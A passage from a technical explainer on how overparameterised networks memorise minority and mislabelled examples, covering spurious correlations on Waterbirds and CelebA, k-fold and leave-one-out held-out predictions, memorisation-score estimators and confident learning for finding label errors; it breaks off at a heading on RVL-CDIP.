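- If the example-specific features have a variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ that stays above zero, with $d \gg \log n$ and $\gamma \gg \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, the model predicts $a$ on every new example. Here $m = \rho n$ is the number of majority examples.

The condition on $d$ ensures that example-specific features barely overlap between examples, so the model can memorise one example without affecting the others. The condition on $\gamma$ ensures that the model learns the spurious feature faster than it memorises examples.

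The theorem shows that a model can rely on a spurious feature even when a perfectly reliable core feature is available, and that training accuracy is identical in both cases. It does not show how much real networks rely on spurious features. A linear model is given its features, whereas a deep network has to learn how to recognise a bird's bill, and may learn this partly from the majority examples. In the theorem's second case, accuracy on new minority examples would be zero. Sagawa and colleagues' networks classified 41% to 66% of the examples in their worst groups correctly, so they had evidently learned something about the core features. The theorem also describes only where training ends, and the explanation of how the loss shrinks towards zero along the way comes from the experiments.

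### Signs of memorisation in real networks

If this explanation is right, networks should rely more on memorisation for minority examples than for majority ones. Bayat and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by estimating each training image's self-influence, another name for the memorisation score. With ordinary training, scores were higher for birds on the "wrong" background. Group DRO lowered them somewhat, particularly for waterbirds on land. Memorisation-aware training, their own method, lowered them further and made them similar across groups.

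Bayat and colleagues estimated these scores with TRAK, which uses saved copies of the trained network, because measuring them exactly would require retraining the network without each image in turn. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single image's score, but an error that affects one group more than another could still distort the comparison.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each group, it zeroed up to three of the neurons with the largest gradients. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups but by up to 11.96 points in one minority group, landbirds on water, while minority test accuracy stayed fairly stable. One would expect this if a few neurons store individual training examples. But 11.96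 points is only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. The network also classified just 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land correctly in training, so it had not fitted the data, and the result may not carry over to networks that have.

*FairDropout* (2025) reports a similar pattern for blond men in CelebA. Fewer neurons had to be removed to change the network's answer on a minority example than on a majority one. In about 75% of cases, removing the neurons that mattered most for a minority training example improved test accuracy on the worst group. This is stronger evidence than the change in training accuracy, because it suggests the memorisation was interfering with predictions on new images.

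### Why larger networks can do worse on rare groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the network while giving every group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. As the network grew, its training error fell to zero and its average test error improved, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. With 90 combinations, the worst-group test error was 26.6%. Among classifiers large enough to fit every training image, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

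Sagawa et al. (2020) suggest that large networks favour solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. Suppose that the look of the bird is misleading in 10% of the Waterbirds images. A network that relies on the bird then has to memorise about 480 of the 4,795 training images, whereas one that relies on the background has to memorise only 240. A small network can't memorise those 240 images, and ignoring them would give it a high loss when the groups are weighted equally, so it has to use the bird.

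In a linear model, the preference for memorising few examples follows from the preference for small weights, because each memorised example adds to the weights' squared norm. If the spurious feature is almost free of noise and the core feature is noisy, the squared norm needed to fit the data grows with the number of minority examples when the model uses the spurious feature, but with the total number of examples when it uses the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the worst-group error can then be at least 2/3 in a sufficiently overparameterised model, while it is below 1/4 in a model with no capacity to memorise. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one, far more than the 19 to 1 ratio in Waterbirds. In simulations, however, they saw the same effect at 9 to 1, and it disappeared when they removed the spurious signal or made the groups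 equal in size.

The explanation also predicts that deleting majority examples should help. In a subset with 56 images from each Waterbirds group, the background is misleading in 112 of the 224 images and the bird in only about 22, so relying on the bird requires memorising fewer images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on such balanced subsets and found that larger networks now did better on the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all of it. Reweighting balances the groups too, but it keeps all the majority examples, so it doesn't change how many examples a network has to memorise under each solution.

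This explanation only works if the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In Bayat and colleagues' model, the core feature predicts the label perfectly and only has to be weaker than the spurious one. The two explanations are compatible, and both probably apply to real photographs, where a bird can be small and partly hidden.

### Malign overfitting

A better training method might still find a perfect fit that ignores the spurious feature. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that for linear classifiers this is sometimes impossible. Their data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the training method knows which example came from which. Each input is

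$$x = y\,\mu_c + y\,\theta\,\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the core direction, $\mu_s$ is a spurious direction at right angles to it, and $\theta$ is the strength of the spurious correlation, which differs between the environments. The robust error is the highest error for any $\theta$ between −1 and 1. For suitable signal strengths and enough input dimensions, the following all hold with a probability of at least 99%:

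- A simple classifier fits every training example with a clear margin.
- Any classifier learned from the data that fits every training example with more than a small minimum margin has a robust error of at least 1/2.
- A two-stage method that doesn't have to fit every example has a robust error below any target chosen in advance.

A classifier that used exactly $\mu_c$ would fit the training data perfectly and ignore the spurious direction. But with so many dimensions, the data don't contain enough information to distinguish this classifier from worse ones that also fit perfectly.

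The two-stage method splits each environment's data in half. It uses one half to train a separate classifier for each environment, and the other half to choose two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, to combine them. The second stage can't memorise anything because it chooses only these two numbers. It must give examples labelled $+1$ the same average score in both environments, which forces $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$ to be about zero. For instance, if $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = -0.5$, then $v_1 = 0.5$ and $v_2 = 1$ make the spurious parts cancel.

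In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, group DRO and four other methods for removing spurious features beat ordinary training in low dimensions. As the dimensions increased, all five fit the training data perfectly and lost their advantage. Wald and colleagues also tested a penalty meant to make a Waterbirds classifier miss birds equally often on both backgrounds. It stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit every image. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference between backgrounds by an average of 20% at every size.

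The theorem depends on a minimum margin, though this can be tiny. Without it, one could take a robust classifier and add a special case for every training example it got wrong. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a deep network could learn the core feature and memorise the exceptions without affecting its other predictions.

### Does size itself do the harm?

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) disputes the claim that larger networks do worse on rare groups. It found that increasing network size did not raise worst-group error, whether the networks were pretrained or started from random weights. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA.

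The findings conflict less than they appear to. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on the worst group when the groups were reweighted, and that ordinary training did badly on that group at every network size. As LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, the 2021 experiments used no balancing. Those experiments therefore don't test whether a large network loses the benefit of reweighting.

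LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and balanced the classes, which doesn't require group labels. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks usually had higher accuracy on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among networks that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40 among those that didn't. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this accuracy kept improving with size well after the fit became perfect. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it fell slightly after that point, and LaBonte and colleagues can't explain the difference. So a perfect fit doesn't always make larger networks worse on rare groups, at least when they start from good pretrained features.

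The results depended heavily on how LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes. When they showed the network examples from the smaller class more often, or gave those examples more weight, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed as training continued and ended no higher than without balancing. They believe the network overfits the rare group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA, because it sees the same few examples so often, an explanation that fits the memorisation account. Discarding examples from the larger class worked best on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy still reached only 74.1%.

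Pretraining does not remove the problem either, since the networks in Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO experiments all started from pretrained weights and still had it. On MultiNLI, *AGRO* (2022) found that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy but left the gap unchanged. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer of several image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%, depending on the setting, while methods designed to protect that group averaged between 63% and 95%.

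## Held-out predictions for every training example

Researchers found the failing groups in these experiments by testing networks on labelled images they had not trained on. Developers rarely have many spare images from a rare group, but they can get a held-out prediction for every example they have by training several networks on different parts of the data.

### The k-fold procedure

The method is ordinary k-fold cross-validation, except that the developer keeps the individual predictions as well as the average error.

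1. Shuffle the $n$ training examples and divide them into $k$ folds of about equal size. Five and ten are common choices for $k$.
2. For each fold, train a new network on the other $k-1$ folds, with the same settings each time.
3. Use that network to predict the examples in the fold it did not train on, and save the probability it gives to every label.
4. Join the $k$ sets of predictions into one list, which has exactly one prediction per example.

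The predictions in this list are out-of-fold. The network that predicts a photograph's label has never trained on that label, so it must rely on what it learned from other examples. The developer can now run the diagnostics that a perfect fit had made useless.

The large network fitted the 1,000 bird photographs perfectly, but with five folds, the out-of-fold predictions might be wrong for 30 of the 600 landbirds and 70 of the 400 waterbirds. The developer would then have 100 photographs to look through and an error rate for each group, 5% for landbirds and 17.5% for waterbirds. Developers can also use the out-of-fold predictions to calculate a meaningful calibration error and to choose the temperature $T$ for temperature scaling.

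The main advantage over a single validation set is that every training example gets a held-out prediction. On Waterbirds, k-fold prediction covers all 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, while a random validation set would contain only about 14 of them. If the true accuracy on this group is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points with 14 images and 6.5 with 56.

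With five folds, each network trains on 80% of the data, so the procedure takes about four times as much compute as one ordinary training run. Five independent random 80/20 splits would take the same amount of compute but leave about a third of the examples ($0.8^5$) without a held-out prediction.

### Leave-one-out predictions from a single fit

If $k = n$, every fold contains one example and the results are leave-one-out predictions. For a network on CIFAR-10, computing them would take 50,000 training runs. For a kernel model, one fit to the full data is enough, and very wide networks trained on squared loss behave like kernel models.

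A kernel model predicts $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j K(x, x_j)$, where $K(x, x_j)$ measures the similarity between the new input and training example $j$. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, which discourages large weights, the coefficients are $\alpha = (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$. Let $A = K(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$ be the matrix that turns the labels into training predictions. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, start from a formula that statisticians have used since 1974. The leave-one-out residual, meaning the label minus the leave-one-out prediction, is

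$$\Delta_i = \frac{y_i - f(x_i)}{1 - A_{ii}}$$

Without the penalty, the model fits every label, so the numerator is zero. $A$ is then the identity matrix, so the denominator is zero too, and the formula gives 0/0. But the limit exists. Because $I - A = \lambda (K + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the numerator is $\lambda$ times entry $i$ of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1} y$, and the denominator is $\lambda$ times diagonal entry $i$ of $(K + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The two factors of $\lambda$ cancel, and letting $\lambda$ go to zero gives

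$$\Delta_i = \frac{(K^{-1} y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}$$

A second derivation shows why this works. Suppose the model trained without example $i$ predicts $p_i$ for it. If we put the example back with $p_i$ as its label, the model already fits it, so the model doesn't change and its coefficient on example $i$ stays at zero. Changing the label from $p_i$ to its value in the full data, $y_i = p_i + \Delta_i$, moves the coefficient from zero to $\Delta_i (K^{-1})_{ii}$. This must equal the coefficient in the full fit, $(K^{-1}y)_i$.

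The same argument gives a closed form for k-fold validation, although Bachmann and colleagues write that there is none. For a fold $B$, the residuals are $[(K^{-1})_{BB}]^{-1} (K^{-1}y)_B$, where the subscripts select the fold's rows and columns.

### A wrong label among five examples

Suppose five photographs share one feature that equals 1, and each also has a private feature that is 1 for that photograph and 0 for the other four. Two different photographs then have a similarity of 1, and each photograph has a similarity of 2 with itself, so $K = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top + I$ and $K^{-1} = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/6$. The labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the last one is wrong.

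| | Label | Training prediction | $(K^{-1}y)_i$ | $(K^{-1})_{ii}$ | Residual $\Delta_i$ | Leave-one-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct example | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mislabelled example | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 5/6 | −1.8 | 0.8 |

The training predictions match all five labels. The shared feature contributes 0.5 to every prediction, and the private features supply the rest: 0.5 for each correct example and −1.5 for the mislabelled fifth example. A model trained without the fifth example has no weight on that example's private feature and predicts 0.8, which has the opposite sign to the label. A model trained without one of the correct examples still gives that example a positive prediction, but only 0.4, because the wrong label is in the training data.

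### How well leave-one-out error tracks test error

Bachmann and colleagues tested the formula on the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Leave-one-out loss and accuracy were close to their test-set values with as few as 500 training examples, and very close with 20,000. The leave-one-out and test-set values also matched when the researchers replaced growing shares of the labels with random ones.

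For that comparison, Bachmann and colleagues scored the leave-one-out predictions against the original labels. A developer has only the given labels, so if 5% of these are wrong, a model that predicts every true label will still have a held-out error of 5%.

Leave-one-out error also reproduced double descent. In a random-features model trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, it and the test error both peaked at about 5,000 features.

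Bachmann and colleagues also tested the formula on ordinary image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They froze all but the last layer, refitted that layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the formula to compute leave-one-out accuracy. For ResNet18, leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and test accuracy was 67.2%. Across the four networks tested, the two accuracies differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The formula is exact here because a last layer fitted on frozen features is a kernel model. If a network learns its features from the same labels, $K$ depends on those labels, so a developer has to retrain the network to get true held-out predictions.

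### The memorisation score

A single held-out prediction is either right or wrong, and it may depend on the network's random starting weights. The memorisation score replaces it with a probability. The score of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability that a network trained on the full training set predicts the given label of example $i$, and $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the same probability for a network trained on everything except example $i$. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If the network always fits its training data, $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is 1, so the score is the probability that a network trained without the example gets it wrong. Feldman, who introduced this definition, showed that the average score equals the generalisation gap in expectation. A large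 gap therefore means the network has memorised many labels.

Measuring the score directly, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 100 training runs without each example, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, made the measurement feasible by using each run for all the examples. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't. If 98% of the networks trained on a photograph classified it correctly and 20% of the others did, its score would be 0.78.

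They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 image was missing from about 1,200 of the training sets on average. By their error bound, the standard error of each score is at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) had memorisation scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% had scores of at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore helped test accuracy more than random ones did, even though some had wrong labels. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a high score doesn't show that a label is wrong.

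Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which memorising one training image helped with one test image of the same class. They counted a pair if the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 test images, of which 774 depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This is good evidence for Feldman's theory that networks need to memorise rare subtypes.

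These scores describe networks trained on only 70% of the data. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* compared them with true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images and found close agreement, although each leave-one-out score came from a single training run.

### A shortcut that leaks the labels

Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training a ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except the last layer, and refitting only that layer on each 70% subset. This was 720 times as fast but missed almost all the high-scoring images. Only 38 scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks.

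The frozen layers had already been trained on every label. They placed a memorised image close to other images with the same label, so a new last layer could classify it correctly without having been trained on it. The refitted layers reached a test accuracy of 75.8%, almost the same as the full network's 75.9%, so their test results would not have revealed the problem.

Bachmann and colleagues also refitted only the last layer, but their held-out predictions were accurate because the frozen layers had been trained on ImageNet and had never used the CIFAR-10 labels. A prediction is properly held out only if no stage of training has used the example's label, including any earlier fine-tuning and any step that selects features by how well they predict the labels.

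### Cheaper estimates of memorisation

Several methods try to estimate the memorisation score from one network or a few. Many rely on the fact that networks usually learn memorised examples late. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* records the point in training after which a network always classifies an example correctly. On CIFAR-100, this measure closely tracked the scores from Feldman and Zhang's method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between the number of epochs in which the network classifies an example correctly and the example's consistency score, which is its held-out accuracy across many networks.

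Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use the cumulative sample loss, which is an example's loss averaged over all training epochs:

$$\text{CSL}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(y_i, f_{w_t}(x_i)\big)$$

Unlike the final loss, this average includes the early epochs, when the losses still differed. Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that it takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation of a method based on retraining, since ordinary training computes these losses anyway. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead.

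**Loss curvature.** Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure how sharply the loss bends when the pixels of a training image change slightly. They add a small random pattern $v$ to the image, measure how much the gradient changes, and average the squared change over several patterns and all epochs:

$$\text{Curv}(x) \propto \text{average of } \big\|\nabla_x L(x + hv) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2$$

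A memorised image tends to have high curvature. With weight decay, the cosine similarity between curvature and Feldman and Zhang's scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence of a link than correlations of the same size would be, because two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a cosine similarity above zero, about 0.5 if both follow an exponential distribution.

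Curvature scores did reveal duplicate images with conflicting labels that the subset-training scores had missed. In networks trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature were such duplicates. Garg and colleagues suggest that Feldman and Zhang's networks had not trained long enough to memorise these images, and that scores based on leaving examples out are unreliable when the training set contains duplicates.

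**Self-influence by TRAK.** TRAK approximates a trained network with a model that is linear in its parameters, and uses this to estimate how each training example affects each prediction. An example's estimated effect on its own prediction serves as its memorisation score, and Bayat and colleagues used it this way on Waterbirds. The original paper, *TRAK* (2023), notes that the method needs a differentiable model and works only as well as the linear approximation. It is therefore riskiest for networks whose features change a lot during training.

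**Turn-over dropout** (Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*) gives each training example its own fixed set of units to switch off whenever the network trains on it, so those units never receive an update from that example. After training, the developer predicts the example twice, once with the units that trained on it and once with the units that didn't. The difference in loss estimates the example's memorisation score, and one training run is enough to estimate it for every example.

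*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) applied this method to all layers of a small network on MNIST, with random labels on 20,000 of the images. Those images had clearly higher scores than the rest, but this is a fairly easy test. The scores also describe a network modified by dropout, which may not memorise the same examples as the network a developer plans to use.

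*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives every training image a random label in addition to its real one. The network trains on the real labels, while an extra output layer, the head, learns to predict the random labels from the network's features. The head's training doesn't affect those features. On ImageNet, with 100,000 different random labels, a head reached about 70% accuracy, so the features contained enough detail to identify most individual images.

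However, the head's accuracy on individual CIFAR-100 images had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image correlated with one another at about 0.9, so noise does not explain the low figure. The two methods measure different things, because a network's features may contain enough detail to identify a particular gull even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it. Random-label heads are useful for studying where in a network such detail is stored, but they can't replace held-out predictions for finding likely mistakes.

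Of these methods, cumulative loss and curvature seem the best to try first for ranking training examples, because they take little compute and researchers have compared such measures with scores from retrained networks. But none of these methods gives the label that the network would have predicted for an example without training on it, so they can't be used to fill in a held-out confusion matrix.

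### Near-duplicates in different folds

Held-out predictions fail if the training data contains a near-copy of the held-out photograph. Suppose the example above also contains an exact copy of the mislabelled fifth photograph, with the same wrong label. If only the original is held out, the model still learns a weight of −1.5 on the private feature from the copy, so it predicts −1 for the original, which matches the wrong label. If both are in the same fold, the model predicts 0.8 for both and the error is visible again.

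Duplicates also distort the memorisation score. Suppose a network gets a photograph right only if it has trained on that photograph or its copy. If each training set is a random 70% of the data, about 70% of the sets that lack the original contain the copy. The estimated score is therefore about 0.3, although the network has memorised the pair.

CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicate images, some of them split between its training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image changed accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-copies or came from the same series of photographs. Becker and colleagues found that suppressing memorisation during training did less harm on ciFAIR-100, a version of the dataset with new test images in place of the duplicates, than on CIFAR-100. So some of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100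 comes from duplicates in the test set.

The remedy is to put related examples in the same fold. Developers can group medical images by patient and photographs by shooting session, and can search for near-copies by comparing images or their features. The right grouping depends on how they will use the network. If they will use it on new patients, all the images from one patient belong in one fold, but if they will use it on new images of the same patients, splitting those images between folds gives a more realistic test.

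### Smaller training sets and rare subtypes

Each fold's network trains on less data than the final one, so it usually makes more mistakes. Feldman and Zhang's networks reached a test accuracy of 72.3% on CIFAR-100 when trained on 70% of the data, compared with 75.9% when trained on all of it. Accuracy can drop more for small groups. With five folds, a network for Waterbirds trains on only about 45 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

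Using more folds reduces this problem but takes more computation. Ten folds take about nine times as much as a single run, compared with four times for five folds. It also helps to spread each rare class or group evenly over the folds, since otherwise one network might train on hardly any examples from that class or group.

Even with more folds, the held-out errors can involve different rare subtypes from the ones the final network gets wrong. If the training set contains only one heron at dusk, a network trained without it will probably get it wrong, so the photograph appears in the list of held-out errors. But the final network has trained on it and, if Feldman is right about how memorisation helps, may recognise the next heron at dusk. The final network may also fail on owls in snow, which are missing from the training set and therefore from the list. The total number of held-out errors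 can still be about right, because the share of training examples that are the only one of their subtype is a good estimate of how often a new example will belong to an unseen subtype. The list is a more reliable guide to which kinds of photographs are under-represented than to which photographs the final network would get wrong.

### Differences between the fold networks

The out-of-fold list mixes predictions from $k$ different networks, which may not be equally confident. Suppose one network typically assigns a probability of 0.10 to the wrong label on a mislabelled photograph, and another assigns 0.02. If the developer sorts all the photographs by the probability of their given labels, lowest first, those from the second network's fold will fill most of the top of the list, even if the first network's fold has just as many wrong labels.

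*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) avoids this problem for measures that compare pairs of examples, such as how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. It compares two predictions only if both come from the same fitted model. Developers can do the same by ranking examples within each fold, or they can calibrate each fold's network before joining the lists.

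The result for each example also depends on chance, especially since memorising networks often classify unseen images differently. If 60% of networks not trained on a photograph would classify it correctly, the photograph has a 40% chance of appearing as an error in a single k-fold run. Repeating the procedure with new folds and starting weights gives several held-out predictions per example, which helps separate consistent errors from chance ones.

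O'Connell and Speiser also explain why k-fold division is better than repeated random splitting for estimating average error. Each example affects the estimate both through its own held-out prediction and by helping to train the networks that predict other examples. A k-fold division gives every example equal weight in both roles, while random splits hold out some examples more often than others, which adds noise. To a first approximation, the variance of the k-fold estimate doesn't depend on $k$, so the main reason to use more folds is to make the training sets larger.

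### Tuning on the same folds

Error estimates from held-out predictions become too optimistic if the developer also uses those predictions to choose the settings. Suppose 20 settings all have a true error of 20%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 held-out predictions. The standard error of each estimate is about 1.3 percentage points. If the estimates are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have an error of about 17.6% by luck. In practice, different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

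Early stopping can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If each network stops at the epoch with the lowest error on its own held-out fold, the labels in that fold have influenced the network. To avoid this, developers can set aside part of the other folds to choose the settings and the stopping time, and use the held-out fold only for the final predictions.

Cross-validation doesn't prevent memorisation. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) fitted degree-20 polynomials to 12 data points, holding out one point at a time to decide when to stop training. The curves still bent to follow individual points. They also did so in an idealised version that used all 12 points for training and 1,000 extra points to decide when to stop.

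### What the estimate says about the deployed network

After cross-validation, developers usually train a final network on all the data and deploy it, so none of the held-out predictions come from the deployed network. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) asked whether the cross-validation error estimates the error of this final network, or only the average error of models that the same procedure would produce from other training sets.

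For least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation provably estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets, rather than the error of the particular model fitted. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals of the full fit, while the model's true error depends on its fitted coefficients. For fixed inputs, the residuals and coefficients are statistically independent, so an unusually low cross-validation error is no evidence that the fitted model is better than average.

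The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but there is reason to expect a similar problem with them. Two final networks with different starting weights can fit the same data perfectly but differ in their accuracy on a rare group, and cross-validation gives both the same estimate. To check the network they will deploy, developers need a test set, even a small one, that they haven't used for training or tuning.

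The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation error are also too narrow. The standard formula treats the $n$ held-out errors as independent, but they are correlated because each example is also used to train the networks that predict the others. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification task with 90 examples and 1,000 features, using ten folds. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The researchers propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance better but requires many more training runs.

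Held-out predictions can't reveal a skew that affects the whole collection, however the folds are chosen. If all 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set were on water and all the landbirds on land, a network that looked only at the background would classify every held-out photograph correctly. The developer would need photographs from outside the collection to discover this.

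## Finding wrong labels in data the network has fitted

A fully fitted network predicts the wrong labels in its training data too, so its final predictions don't reveal them. Developers can instead compare each label with the prediction of a network that wasn't trained on that example, or with a prediction the network made early in training, before it memorised the exceptions. A method from November 2026 also finds many wrong labels using the fitted network's gradients.

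### Confident learning

Confident learning is a popular method based on held-out predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced it in *Confident Learning* (2019). It uses each example's given label and a held-out probability for every possible label, which k-fold cross-validation supplies. The probability of the given label is called the example's self-confidence.

1. **Set a threshold for each label.** The threshold $t_j$ is the average self-confidence of the examples labelled $j$.
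2. **Count the confident predictions.** For each example, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of them. If no label reaches its threshold, leave the example out. The resulting table is the confident joint, in which $C_{ij}$ is the number of examples labelled $i$ but counted as $j$.
3. **Scale the counts.** Rescale each row to add up to $n_i$, the number of examples labelled $i$. The estimated number of examples labelled $i$ that belong to class $j$ is then

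$$n_i\,\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

4. **Prune.** Remove the examples counted under a label other than their own. Alternatively, use step 3 to decide how many examples to remove from each class, and remove those with the lowest self-confidence.

Suppose there are two classes, with a threshold of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B.

| Given label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
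| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | A |
| A | 0.35 | 0.65 | B, so a suspected error |
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | Neither |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | Neither |

A simpler rule would flag the last three examples, because the most probable label for each differs from its given one, but confident learning flags only one of them. The model gives A an average probability of 0.8 on examples labelled A, so a probability of 0.7 for A is weak evidence that an example labelled B should be labelled A. Using a separate threshold for each class keeps the method from flagging labels just because the model is more confident about one class than another.

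If 100 examples are labelled A, and the method counts 60 as A, 15 as B and 25 as neither, step 3 scales the first two counts to 80 and 20. The method therefore estimates that 20 of the labels are wrong, although it confidently identified only 15.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. The main condition is that errors in the predicted probabilities are too small to move any of them across a threshold. The proof also assumes that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Leopard images may be labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but a blurred leopard image must be no more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than a clear one.

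The method finds no wrong labels if a developer uses a fully fitted network's predictions on its own training data. Suppose the network gives every training example's label a probability of 0.999. Both thresholds are then 0.999, and an example of class B mislabelled as A has a probability of only 0.001 for B. So the method counts every example under its given label and estimates that no labels are wrong.

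### Early results and the audit of test sets

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels, using four-fold cross-validation. With 20% of the labels wrong, spread over all pairs of classes, it found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% wrong, the figures were 91% and 78%. Removing the flagged images and retraining raised test accuracy from 78.4% to 91.1% with 20% wrong, and from 60.2% to 86.7% with 40% wrong. With 70% wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%, presumably because the networks that supplied the predictions had learned from mostly wrong labels.

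On ImageNet, the confident joint also revealed problems with the classes. Its largest off-diagonal count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile". It also showed that ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. Human reviewers found a problem with 58% of a random sample of 500 flagged images. Some were simply mislabelled, while others showed more than one object or came from overlapping classes.

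Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged example they checked, and the researchers counted its label as wrong unless at least three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The results for four image datasets show how much this varied:

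| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed errors as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The researchers then compared 34 ImageNet networks on only the images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. None of the networks had trained on these images, so the larger ones had not memorised the wrong labels. They had probably learned the original labellers' common mistakes from the training set. Held-out predictions can therefore agree with a wrong label if similar mistakes are common in the training data.

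### Systematic errors in RVL-CDIP

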